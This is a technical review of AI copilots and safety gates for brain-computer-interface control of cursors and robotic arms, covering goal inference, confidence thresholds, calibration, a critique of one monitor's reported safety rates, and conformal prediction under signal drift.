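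The man also had to lift a named cube from a pair 10 cm apart. He succeeded in 92% of trials with help and 46% without, and help cut his median time from 26.3 to 8.3 seconds. The software did not know which cube the researchers had named. He lifted the wrong cube once in 24 assisted trials. He never lifted the wrong one without help, but he failed 13 times by pushing the cube out of reach or running out of time. In another test by Muelling and colleagues, he grasped the named block in 32 of 36 trials, and only one of the four failures came from a wrong inference about his goal.

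If the system guessed wrong, the user could regain full control by steering out of the cone. That is hard near the object, where the user's share of control falls to a thousandth. Muelling and colleagues therefore describe a "break away" rule that raises the user's share when the decoded command and the assistance differ widely. As with Robot Trajectron, a large decoding error can also trigger this rule.

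### The UCLA study: decoder and cursor copilot

Lee, Lee and colleagues tried a similar division of labour at UCLA with EEG, a far weaker signal (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2025). According to UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

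The decoder first used a neural network to extract features from the EEG while participants performed or attempted actions such as moving the left leg. A Kalman filter then turned these features into a two-dimensional velocity, weighing each new measurement against a prediction much as Robot Trajectron V2 does. The team kept adjusting the decoder while participants used it.

EEG electrodes pick up eye movements, and people look where they want a cursor to go, so a decoder can appear to detect intent when it is detecting gaze. To prevent this, the team used a training task in which a prompt such as "Left Leg" appeared at one of eight positions, and the cursor moved towards the prompt if the decoder recognised the action. The position was chosen without regard to the action, so eye position gave the decoder no useful information about the action. The team then tried to recover the prompt's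 position from the network's internal activity and did not consistently beat chance (12.5%).

The cursor copilot was a second, fairly small neural network, trained for 1.2 million steps by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Its memory layer allowed earlier movements to affect its output. According to co-author Sangjoon Lee, quoted in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025), the copilots infer intent by combining the decoder's current output with the history of control, the dynamics of the task and information about the surroundings, such as video of the arm.

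In the cursor test, participants had 24 seconds per target to reach one of eight positions on a circle and stay there for half a second. The 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that their target hit rate rose 2.1-fold with the copilot for the healthy participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. An earlier abstract on the study's data page, *Data* (2025), gives 4.3-fold for the paralysed participant. A goal is much easier to infer among eight evenly spaced targets than among the dozens of buttons and links on an ordinary screen.

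### The UCLA arm and its wrong picks

The arm copilot used a camera above a table with four blocks and four crosses. An image-recognition model searched the picture for "small cube" and "cross", which took about 0.4 seconds. The user steered the arm horizontally, and software lowered the hand as it approached a block or cross. Once the hand came within 2.54 cm of the centre of either, the arm automatically picked up or put down a block. It then could not start another pick-up or put-down for five seconds.

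Participants therefore still steered most of the way, as in Pittsburgh. They chose a goal by bringing the hand close to it, and the copilot took over for the delicate last step. In the simplest test, participants had to move one block to one cross. The study's supplement lists the number of successful trials.

| Participant | Success without copilot | Success with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
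| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In the longer test, participants moved all four blocks to crosses in a prescribed order. The paralysed participant could not do this without the copilot. With it, he took about six and a half minutes and had a success rate of 93%. That rate seems to count blocks rather than whole runs, since it matches 26 of the 28 blocks in his seven runs.

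He succeeded 93% of the time with four blocks but only 31% of the time with one, and the rules probably explain much of the difference. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of steering. In the four-block test, he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. The copilot made each grasp possible, but he needed the chance to correct mistakes to finish reliably.

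When the copilot had the wrong target, the arm carried out the wrong action. In the man's first four long runs, the arm acted on a goal only if the hand was close to it and the goal scored highest on a formula that included the direction of movement. This rule once made the arm pick up a block out of order, which lost him 5.3 seconds. Twice it stopped him from placing a block on a cross he had already reached, which delayed him by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. The standard rule, which used closeness alone, can still go wrong if noise pushes the hand over a neighbouring block, 12 to 14 cm away.

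Unlike spilled tea, a block placed on the wrong cross can be put right with two extra actions, one to pick it up and one to put it down again. The team measured such detours by counting the actions it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the participant's sequence into the prescribed one.

The participants were also a selected group, so the gains were measured in people whose signals were already usable. The team tested two more people with paraplegia for a day each, but their EEG did not change clearly enough when they attempted leg movements. The team notes that other actions might have worked for them. Another person with a spinal cord injury achieved cursor control in pilot tests but left for personal reasons.

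In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche who was not involved in the work, called it a preliminary proof of concept. He noted that it included a single patient, was not a randomised trial, and used tasks not designed to simulate daily life. He also said the approach helps "without taking control away from the user". That is fair for the steering but less so for the last part of the movement, where the arm acted without a further command. The 2026 review names unknown targets and changing surroundings as the next problems to solve.

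### NI-ACT: one reading of the brain, one complete grasp

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed steering altogether. It used recordings from electrodes in the brains of monkeys reaching for targets, often around barriers. A neural network compressed about a second of this activity into 128 numbers and estimated which of seven directions the monkey was aiming in. On recordings not used in training, the estimate was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

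The output went to a policy that controlled a simulated robotic arm. The system read the brain signal once per attempt and kept the result fixed. About every half second, the policy planned new movements from two camera images and the positions of the arm's joints. This was a replay test with recorded brain activity, so no live animal took part and the activity could not respond to the arm's movements.

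A policy with cameras can appear to follow the brain signal while ignoring it. If training scenes always contain one obvious object to grasp, the policy learns to grasp that object and succeeds regardless of the signal. Li and colleagues prevented this by placing three coloured cubes in each scene, at three of the seven directions. For every layout, a scripted controller tried to pick up each cube in turn. The same image was therefore paired with three different correct targets, so a policy using vision alone could identify the right one only a third of the time.

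Each demonstration came with a brain recording for the matching direction. On 30 new scenes, the arm lifted the intended cube 27 times and never lifted a wrong one.

The team then kept the scene and policy the same but swapped in a recording of a monkey aiming in a different direction. Successes fell from 27 to 0. In 14 scenes, the new direction had no cube, so failure was certain and those results reveal little. In the other 16, the arm never lifted the original target. It lifted the cube in the new direction 13 times and nothing three times.

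The swap also shows the danger of goal-level control. When the false goal pointed to a real object, the arm completed the grasp in 81% of scenes, the same as its success rate with correct goals across all test scenes. The policy could not detect that the goal was wrong, because every cube was an equally sensible target.

### Why a fuller pattern led to more grasps

Li and colleagues compared three ways of passing the goal to the policy, using 132 scenes in total. The label was a list of seven numbers, with a 1 for the decoded direction and a 0 for each of the other six.

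| What the policy received | Completed grasps |
|---|---|
| Label for the decoded direction | 91 (69%) |
| The direction as two coordinates | 86 (65%) |
| The full pattern of 128 numbers | 107 (81%) |

Neither the policy given the label nor the one given the full pattern lifted a wrong cube off the table. The 12-point gain came entirely from one policy finishing grasps that the other did not.

A further test showed that the full pattern worked better than the label because the policy could make better use of its form, not because it contains finer details of what the monkey intended. The team replaced each pattern with the average for its decoded direction. This removes everything specific to that attempt, so the average contains no more information about the monkey's goal than the label does. On the 102 scenes used for this test, the averaged pattern led to 83 grasps, the full pattern to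 80 and the label to 70.

The policy received the full pattern through a separate input, so the team also tried the label that way. The label did even worse there, with 55 grasps. Li and colleagues leave open whether the full pattern helps because it has more values or because similar directions have similar patterns. Testing a random set of 128 numbers for each direction would distinguish these explanations. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the full pattern's lead shrank from six grasps to two when the team drew other brain recordings for the first 30 scenes.

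The choice of brain area made a larger difference. In one monkey, recordings from the same time window led to 70 grasps when they came from the primary motor cortex, which drives movement, and 102 when they came from the premotor cortex, which helps prepare it. When the monkey's hand had to go around a barrier, the premotor signal kept indicating the final target, while the motor signal followed the detour. In a second monkey, activity from before the cue to move was enough for 20 grasps in 30 scenes, which is encouraging for people who can form an intention but cannot move. The comparison of brain areas, however, comes from one session with one animal.

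Even this strong signal drifted between sessions. A decoder trained on three sessions was 71–87% accurate on a fourth, compared with 91–99% within a session. Ten labelled attempts per direction from the new day raised accuracy to 83–91%, so a short daily calibration would recover much of the loss. Li and colleagues showed that one reading can be enough for a grasp, but they did not test a conventional decoder that steers the arm continuously, so the advantage over steering is inferred from the design.

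### A live user who can reverse the command

*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) tested goal-level control with 18 healthy people and a real robot arm. The user wore a headset and looked at an object for three seconds to select it. Two options then appeared beside the object, "Place" on the left and "Use" on the right. The user imagined pushing with the left arm to choose "Place" or pulling with the right hand to choose "Use", and the EEG decoder had to produce the same output three times in a row. A general-purpose robot policy, which the team had adapted with about 90 minutes of demonstrations, then carried out the movement.

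The tasks were drinking from a mug, putting a spoon in a drawer and putting a plate in an oven, and the success rates were nearly perfect. The headset displayed the chosen command for five seconds and the user could reverse it by looking away, so these rates don't show that the EEG was accurate. With only two options, an attentive user could get every command right even if a coin toss replaced the decoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking could have handled all the input, but they kept the EEG to spread the work over two channels.

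The reversal can cause unwanted movement. Looking away before the system has settled on an action clears the selection, but looking away afterwards makes the robot carry out the opposite action on the same object. This helps if the system misread "Use" as "Place", but a user who has realised that they picked the wrong object wants neither action.

### When the user changes their mind

Suppose the arm is halfway to the cup when the user decides to pick up a book instead. With the Pittsburgh and UCLA arms, the user can steer towards the book if the hand isn't already too close to the cup. With NI-ACT, the change has no effect because the goal stays fixed until the attempt ends, and an attempt can last more than 20 seconds. Li and colleagues list handling goal changes during an attempt as future work.

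Reading the goal repeatedly is the obvious remedy, but it brings back some of the noise that the single reading removed. For example, suppose a decoder is right 90% of the time and reads the goal five times during a reach. If each reading replaces the last and errors are independent, only 59% of reaches avoid a wrong turn (0.9⁵).

A system can instead combine the readings through Bayes' rule. The more the readings favour one goal, the more contrary readings it then takes to change the estimate. If the agent gives the cup a 99.9% probability, the book is the only alternative, and each output of "book" favours the book by 7 to 1, it takes four such outputs before the book becomes more likely. If the agent also assumes a 5% chance that the user has switched goals before each reading, two are enough. But two misread outputs can then send the arm to the book when the user still wants the cup.

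*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) presents an algorithm for this problem. In one example, a guide robot escorts a pedestrian whose destination is unknown. If the pedestrian seems to change destination, the robot updates its estimate and adjusts its help. The method assumes that the robot observes every human action correctly and has a complete list of possible goals. Neither assumption holds for a brain-controlled arm, where an apparent change of mind may be a decoding error.

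The user can also correct a wrong goal sooner if the robot's movement makes that goal visible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) notes that a robot can be highly confident about a goal while the user has no way of knowing which one. Its method makes the movement reveal the goal, so an arm that has inferred "tissue" heads unmistakably for the tissue. With hindsight optimization, the arm often heads between two likely goals, and the user can't tell which one it will reach for. Showing the goal early is especially valuable with a slow decoder, because a correction may take several seconds to register.

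### When the agent cannot see the object

An object may be missing from the agent's list because nobody included it. The UCLA camera looked for small cubes and crosses, so a user had no way to put a block on a bare patch of table. The team notes that its image model can search for other objects, but someone has to specify them. The Pittsburgh library had the same limit. Muelling and colleagues also built a version that found grasp points on unfamiliar objects, but an operator tested it with a game controller instead of a BCI.

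*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with one that changes during the task. A large language model proposes plausible next goals, given a description of the scene and of the goals the user has already completed or rejected. If the user has just opened the oven, the model may add "put food in the oven" to the list. The system then updates each goal's probability from the user's joystick movements, as BRACE does.

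In a study with 12 people, this reduced the time they spent steering. Participants still had to correct the arm's fine movements because the skills the language model wrote were imperfect. A goal-only interface would not have let them make these corrections.

If the user's input fits none of the proposed goals, Fu and colleagues' system returns full control to the user. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a similar rule by Zurek and colleagues, whose robot checks whether any known goal can explain the user's behaviour. This is a sensible fallback with a joystick. With a brain signal, input that fits no goal may just be noise, and returning control may help little. The paralysed participant in the UCLA study failed all 32 single-block trials without the copilot, and the man in Pittsburgh never got a cube onto the platform unaided. For them, it may be better for the arm to stop and offer a list of choices.

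An object on the list can also be out of the camera's view. In one of the Pittsburgh tests, a participant moved a block across the table as many times as she could in two minutes. In the first session, the arm sometimes hid the block from the camera. She made 7, 2 and 6 transfers with help, and 4, 6 and 2 without. For the second session, the team asked her to wait until the camera had found the block again, and made the hand harder to open by accident. She then made 4 and 7 transfers with help, and 1 and 0 without.

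Waiting worked because the block was only briefly hidden. A cup behind a cereal box stays hidden, and a goal signal like NI-ACT's, which gives a direction but doesn't identify an object, would point at the box. The arm might then pick up the box instead. A system that also decoded "cup" could detect the mismatch and stop, move its camera or ask. Li and colleagues plan to add the object's identity and the type of grasp to the signal, but each addition must also be decoded correctly. If direction, object and grasp are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

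## Acting only when the decoder is confident

The copilots above nearly always move the device, even when the decoder's output is doubtful. A confidence gate lets the copilot do nothing, usually by halting the device, when the decoder's confidence is too low. The idea is common. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review of research on EEG and similar signals, found that 34% of the papers it covered used a measure of uncertainty to reject difficult samples.

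### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a wrong action costs C, a halt costs h and a right action costs nothing. If the decoder's best guess is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than halting when

(1 − p) × C < h, which means p > 1 − h/C

If a wrong action has a loss of C = 10 and a halt has a loss of h = 1, the device should act only when the probability p that it has read the command correctly is above 0.9. At p = 0.8, acting would have an average loss of 2, twice that of a halt. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of rule to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957 and 1970.

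The threshold depends on how bad a wrong move is compared with a halt. For the full cup of tea in the first section, where a spill is twenty times worse than a repeated attempt, the threshold is 0.95. If a wrong move is only twice as bad as a halt, it drops to 0.5. If a halt is worse than a wrong move, the threshold falls below zero, and the arm should always act on its best guess.

The penalty for a halt, h, is also easy to underestimate, because the next attempt may fail too. If the gate lets through one attempt in eight, the user needs eight attempts on average to make the arm do anything. A designer who counts only the first pause will set h too low and the threshold too high.

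### When 90% does not mean 90%

The rule assumes that p is the real probability of being right, but the decoder supplies only its confidence. Researchers measure the mismatch by sorting guesses into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of guesses in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of guesses in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

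Take 100 guesses that fall into two bins.

| Average confidence | Guesses | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 passes the 60 guesses in the upper bin. The designer expects three of these to be wrong, but 18 are. With a penalty of C = 10 per mistake and h = 1 per halt, the 18 mistakes and 40 halts add up to 220, while never moving would give a total penalty of 100.

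Besides a low ECE, a useful gate requires that the decoder's right guesses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A decoder that is right 27% of the time and always reports 27% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which guesses to trust.

EEG decoders can meet this second condition, at least within a session. Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, compared six decoders on four public datasets. On one dataset, discarding the 70% of trials with the lowest confidence raised a decoder's accuracy from under 60% to over 80%. Neural networks were usually the most accurate, but they were overconfident. Two simpler methods gave more trustworthy probabilities, though one of them needed a correction first.

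The team did not test signals unlike those in the training data, such as EEG from a user who is resting or thinking about something else. If the decoder has no option for rest, these signals may produce a guess confident enough to pass the gate and cause a false activation.

### GUARDIAN, step by step

Kim and Parker Jones combined a confidence gate with several other checks in a system called GUARDIAN. Its monitor works as follows:

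1. A decoder turns a window of EEG into probabilities for grasp, release, move and rotate.
2. To counter overconfidence, the monitor mixes these with a uniform distribution, which gives each command 25%. The new probability is w × decoder's probability + (1 − w) × 0.25. The weight w is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.5, depending on the decoder. With w at 0.6, probabilities of 57%, 21%, 13% and 9% become 44%, 23%, 18% and 15%.
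3. The monitor computes the normalized entropy of the result, −Σ p ln p / ln 4. This is 0 if one command has all the probability and 1 if all four are equally likely. At 0.75 or above, the robot halts.
4. It measures signal strength between 20 and 45 cycles a second, where muscle activity contaminates EEG. If the average across electrodes is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the user's baseline, the robot halts.
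5. It applies the flipping measure described in the first section. Three changes in nine steps are enough for a halt.
6. Planning software turns the command into a goal and a plan. The monitor checks that the objects are within reach, that the robot's configuration is safe and that each step can follow from the one before. A plan to grasp, for instance, requires an empty gripper.

The command goes to the robot only if it passes every check. The last check resembles a risk filter because it depends on the robot's situation as well as the signal.

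Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN by replaying 5,184 recorded trials from nine people. They paired the monitor with four decoders: two small neural networks (EEGNet and one other), a "Riemannian" decoder based on how the electrodes' signals vary together, and RealIntent, which uses hand-designed features such as the strength of each brain rhythm.

| Decoder | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Trials halted | "Safety rate" |
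|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46.0% | 59.9% | 0.223 | 52.3% | 94.2% |
| Riemannian | 30.0% | 72.8% | 0.410 | 68.1% | 95.8% |
| Small neural network | 28.0% | 55.6% | 0.316 | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| RealIntent | 27.0% | 55.6% | 0.287 | 71.2% | 97.0% |

The worst decoder has the highest safety rate.

### Checking the safety rate

The safety rate is the share of trials in which the monitor halted when the decoder was wrong or acted when it was right. Kim's slides, *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces*, give the same definition and results.

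A monitor can score well on this measure by always halting the decoder. If the decoder is right 27% of the time, halting is the correct decision in the other 73% of trials. The score can also improve as the system becomes less useful. Over a 50-minute test session, decoding accuracy fell from 48.2% to 42.9% and halts rose from 49.2% to 57.9% of trials, yet the safety rate rose from 93.8% to 95.2%.

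Still, 97% is far above 73%, so halting alone does not explain it. Given RealIntent's accuracy, halt rate and safety rate, only one set of outcomes is possible. Per 100 trials, it is:

| | Decoder right | Decoder wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acted | 26.4 | 2.4 | 28.8 |
| Robot halted | 0.6 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Total | 27.0 | 73.0 | 100 |

About 92% of the executed commands must therefore have been right. The same calculation gives 90–92% for the other three decoders.

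RealIntent's gate would be close to perfect. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the highest accuracy that any gate can reach on the cases it lets through. It is the decoder's overall accuracy divided by the share of cases let through, up to a maximum of 100%. For RealIntent, this is 27/28.8, or 94%. The table also implies that, of every 100 trials, 71.2 were halted and the decoder was right in only 0.6 of those. That is less than 1%, whereas picking one of the four commands at random would be right 25% of the time.

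The paper's calibration data contradict such a sharp separation. RealIntent's guesses were right 29% of the time when its confidence averaged 55%, 23% of the time at 85%, and 41% of the time at 94%. Above 50% confidence, no decoder exceeded 53% accuracy in any bin.

(The same data include bins with confidence below 25%, which is impossible for the most probable of four commands. Kim and Parker Jones may have counted the probabilities of all four commands instead. That does not affect the upper bins, because a command with more than 50% is always the top choice.)

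A gate that used confidence alone, with a threshold of 0.9, let RealIntent act in 13.4% of trials and had a safety rate of 70.3%, which implies that about 40% of executed commands were right. With the penalties used above, mistakes and halts would total 167 penalty points per 100 trials, compared with 100 for never moving. The full monitor would have to raise accuracy from 40% to 92% while letting through twice as many commands.

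It is hard to see where that improvement could come from. In the paper's tests of each component, removing the entropy check lowered the safety rate the most, by 7 to 12 points, while removing the artifact, flipping or logical check lowered it by less than 5 points each. But entropy is calculated from the same four probabilities as confidence, so it adds little information about which guesses are right.

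The printed settings are also inconsistent with the results. For the Riemannian decoder, w is 0.5. Even if this decoder gives one command a probability of 100%, mixing changes the four probabilities to 62.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Their normalized entropy is 0.774, above the limit of 0.75. The gate could therefore never open, yet the robot reportedly acted in 31.9% of trials.

The paper sets w to 0.6 for RealIntent and the small neural network, so a command needs about 90% confidence to pass the entropy check. RealIntent reached that level in roughly 13% of trials and the small network in 15%, but the robot reportedly acted in 29–30% of trials for both. Either the experiments used settings or code different from those in the paper, or the results contain errors.

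The safety rates of 94–97% are therefore not evidence that a monitor can make a near-chance decoder safe. A separate test with artificial noise isn't evidence of this either, because the noise makes most guesses wrong, so most halts are correct.

Parts of the work remain useful. The calibration results show that a decoder's confidence may mean little on a later day. The artifact and flipping checks can catch bad signals that a confidence gate would miss, and the logical checks can stop commands that make no sense for the robot's current state. All of this takes less than a millisecond per decision, and the system can record which check caused each halt. Measuring how much the checks help would require a new test that reports wrong actions and blocked correct commands separately.

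### Recalibrating the decoder

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The software divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax, with T chosen on data with known intentions so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. The scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 from the first section gave "grasp" a confidence of 57%. With T = 2, this falls to 41%, but "grasp" remains the top command, so accuracy does not change. A T below 1 corrects underconfidence, which makes a gate halt too often.

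The effect of temperature scaling on EEG decoders varies. In Suurmeijer and colleagues' tests, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of an underconfident decoder from 0.186 to 0.066 on one set of recordings. On the recordings that Kim and Parker Jones also used, the ECE fell only from 0.156 to 0.146. In Kim and Parker Jones's test, scaling lowered the Riemannian decoder's ECE from 0.410 to 0.287, which is still too high to trust a confidence threshold of 0.9.

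Recalibration also leaves the order of the guesses almost unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot show that a correction that never reverses this order cannot improve the trade-off between acting often and acting correctly. If the gate lets through the top 30% of guesses, the same guesses pass before and after. The correction only tells the designer where to put the threshold. (Temperature scaling can reorder a few guesses when there are more than two commands, but the effect is small.)

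Correctly calibrating a decoder like RealIntent would lower its 94% confidence to about 41%. A gate that requires 90% confidence would then block every command. That is the right outcome when a robotic arm is holding hot tea, but it leaves the user without a working device.

To let more correct commands through at the same error rate, the gate must better distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's image-recognition tests, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most. The benefit may not carry over to EEG. On the recordings shared with GUARDIAN, Suurmeijer and colleagues found that five networks together were barely more accurate than one (72.3% against 71.8%) and had a higher ECE.

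### When to Act

*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) presents a gate for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device must predict the user's next action, such as reaching or pouring, and support it without amplifying an involuntary movement. If confidence in the prediction is high enough, the gate switches to ACT and the device assists. Otherwise the gate stays on HOLD, and the device follows the user's movement without adding force.

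A halt does little harm here because the user can still move unaided. Someone who depends on a brain-controlled arm can't fall back on their own movement, so the same threshold would hinder them far more.

The team trained its predictor on recordings of 32 people cooking, using their gaze, hand movements and simple features of the scene. It had to predict which of 21 types of action would begin half a second later. For people who weren't in the training data, it was right 40% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.403. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.071. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the original confidence to the observed accuracy, reduced it to 0.039. Accuracy stayed about the same.

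Calibration allows a simple guarantee. If confidence and accuracy differ by at most e among the guesses above the threshold, then

share of actions that are right ≥ threshold − e

With a confidence threshold of 0.8 and a calibration error e of 0.04, at least 76% of the actions are right. The ECE of 0.039 cannot simply be used as e, because it averages over all guesses and the error may be larger among the most confident ones. The guarantee also no longer holds if e grows after calibration.

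Gaus and colleagues then replayed the recordings through the gate, with some smoothing and separate thresholds for switching on and off to prevent flicker. At a threshold of 0.5, 80% of actions were right with temperature scaling and 62% without it. The paper reports this as a 47% relative improvement, but the increase from 62% to 80% is 29%. The calibrated gate also acted less than half as often. Much of the gain probably comes from acting less often, since a higher threshold on the original scores would also have let fewer guesses through.

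The gate can run in a balanced mode, which acts about half the time and is right in 65% of those cases, or in a cautious mode, which acts a quarter of the time and is right in 80%. By Rabanser and Papernot's formula, a perfect gate on a predictor with 40% accuracy would be right in 80% and 100% of cases, respectively. The gate could therefore be improved, but its results are plausible for a weak predictor, unlike GUARDIAN's.

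The test used no brain signals or live users, and the cooks had none of the movements the device is meant to suppress. Gaus and colleagues plan tests with the device itself and suggest recalibrating it for each patient.

### Sets of commands with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single best guess with a set of commands that contains the intended one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any decoder:

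1. The user makes a number of attempts with known intentions, say 99.
2. For each attempt, the software computes a strangeness score, for example 1 minus the probability that the decoder gave to the intended command.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.80.
4. For each new signal, the set includes every command with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.

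If the decoder outputs 57% for grasp, 21% for release, 13% for move and 9% for rotate, the set of likely commands contains grasp and release, so the arm can halt or ask the user to choose. If the output is 85%, 8%, 4% and 3%, only grasp remains and the arm acts. The set can be empty when no command is probable enough, which suggests an unusual signal.

The guarantee holds even if the decoder is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor decoder produces larger sets, so the arm acts less often. The guarantee requires only that the new attempt and the calibration attempts be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order.

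*ConformalHDC* (2026), which applies the method to neural decoding, also gives a version with a separate cut-off for each command. The 90% then holds for each command, such as "rotate", as well as for all commands together, so failures on a rare command can't be offset by good results on common ones. This version requires enough calibration attempts for every command.

### The guarantee does not cover the actions

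The 90% applies to all sets, including those that make the arm halt. Suppose a decoder with two commands produces a single command in 25% of cases and both in the other 75%. A set with both commands can't be wrong, so every error falls among the 25% of cases in which the arm acts. If 10% of all sets are wrong, then 40% of the arm's actions are wrong.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula for two commands:

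error rate when acting = (error rate of all sets − share of empty sets) / share of single-command sets

With conformal prediction, the decoder outputs a set of possible commands, and the arm acts only when the set contains exactly one. The designer chooses a target for how often the set may omit the intended command. To estimate an upper limit on the share of the arm's actions that are wrong, the designer subtracts the fraction of sets that are empty from this target, then divides by the fraction that contain one command. This doesn't require knowing what the user intended during use, but it does assume that calibration and new data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. A stricter target lowers the numerator but also enlarges the sets, so the arm acts less often.

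The error rate among the cases selected for action can be much higher than the nominal rate. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) describes Jin and Candès's analysis of drug-discovery data, which used a nominal error rate of 1%. Of the prediction sets that contained only the label "active", more than 30% missed the true outcome. One remedy, explained in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is to compute the cut-off using only the calibration cases that would have passed the same selection. For an assistive arm, these would be the attempts on which it would have acted.

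### How drift breaks the guarantee

Attempts are no longer exchangeable when signals change over time, for example if the cut-off was set using Monday's attempts and the electrodes sit differently on Tuesday. The intended command's probability may then often fall below 20%, which drops it from the set and leaves a wrong command as the only member. The arm then acts on that wrong command, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

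Differences between people cause the same failure. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested four conformal methods on the task of sorting clinical EEG events, such as seizure patterns and eye movements, into six classes. All four methods fell well short of their targets when the test patients were not among the calibration patients. Even when the recordings were divided at random, where the guarantee should hold, the standard method's sets contained the right class only 53% of the time, against a target of 80%. Differences between patients can't explain that result, so something in the set-up or the code probably violated the method's assumptions.

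The most direct remedy is to recalibrate each day. A 90% target needs at least 9 attempts with known intentions, and a 99% target needs at least 99. At 7.5 seconds per attempt, the pace of the recordings used for GUARDIAN, 99 attempts take about 12 minutes. Calibrating a separate cut-off for each of four commands would take four times as long. Daily recalibration also doesn't protect against drift later in the day.

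### Adjusting the guarantee during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, updates its prediction sets as the device runs. According to *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026), this method restores the intended error rate over the long run even when the data drift.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, applied it to shared control. A joystick gives two numbers, but a robotic arm with seven joints needs seven speeds. Their neural network predicts these speeds and a range around each, and the conformal method widens or narrows the ranges so that they contain the user's intended movement 90% of the time. After each step, it adjusts the error rate that it uses to set the next range:

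new rate = old rate + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the range did not contain the intended movement and 0 if it did. A miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, while a success raises the rate by 0.0005, which narrows the next range. Nine successes offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

In a test with recorded movements towards a cup, the network's original ranges contained the intended movement 52.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the adaptive ranges. Three people new to the task then chose their own joystick inputs for a given arm movement. For them, the original ranges contained the intended movement less than 10% of the time. Adaptation brought the rate closer to 90%, but the recordings were too short for it to reach that level.

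The guarantee is weak over short periods. With these settings, the miss rate can differ from 10% by up to 181 divided by the number of steps, so it could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a rate below about 20% takes 1,810 steps. A joystick produces that many readings quickly, but a brain-controlled arm that receives one command every five seconds would need two and a half hours. The misses may also cluster, for example in the minutes after an electrode slips.

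Zhao and colleagues used the width of the ranges as a warning signal. In the cup task, the average prediction error was 0.018 when the ranges were wide and 0.010 when they were narrow, so the warning picks out riskier moments. It could stop the arm or make it ask for clarification, but the team tested neither response.

The greatest obstacle for a BCI is that every update requires knowing what the user intended. In these tests, demonstrations provided that information. In daily use, the system has only the decoder's output, and learning from it would treat the decoder's mistakes as correct. The system could prompt the user to attempt known commands from time to time, or infer mistakes from the user's corrections. But if a user is too tired to correct a wrong movement, the system will record the movement as a success and become less cautious.

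## Waiting for sustained evidence before moving

A confidence gate checks one window of signal at a time. A resting user produces thousands of windows an hour, and some will resemble a command closely enough to pass. Other safeguards therefore make the device wait until the evidence for a command has lasted for some time.

### Which command, and whether the user wants it now

A device with a four-command decoder must detect whether the user wants to give a command now, as well as which one. *Automatic artefact removal in a self-paced hybrid brain-computer interface system* distinguishes periods of intentional control, when the user means to give a command, from periods of no control, when the user is reading the screen, thinking, talking or resting. The no-control periods usually last much longer, so a seemingly low error rate can still cause many false activations.

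Mason and Birch (2000), in *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, described an early switch that a user could operate at any time. On recorded EEG, it detected 38–81% of intended activations, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 11.6%. A later system, in *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*, detected 40.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate is too high for everyday use, according to the paper, because it means a false activation about every six seconds. (The system evidently made about 17 decisions a second.)

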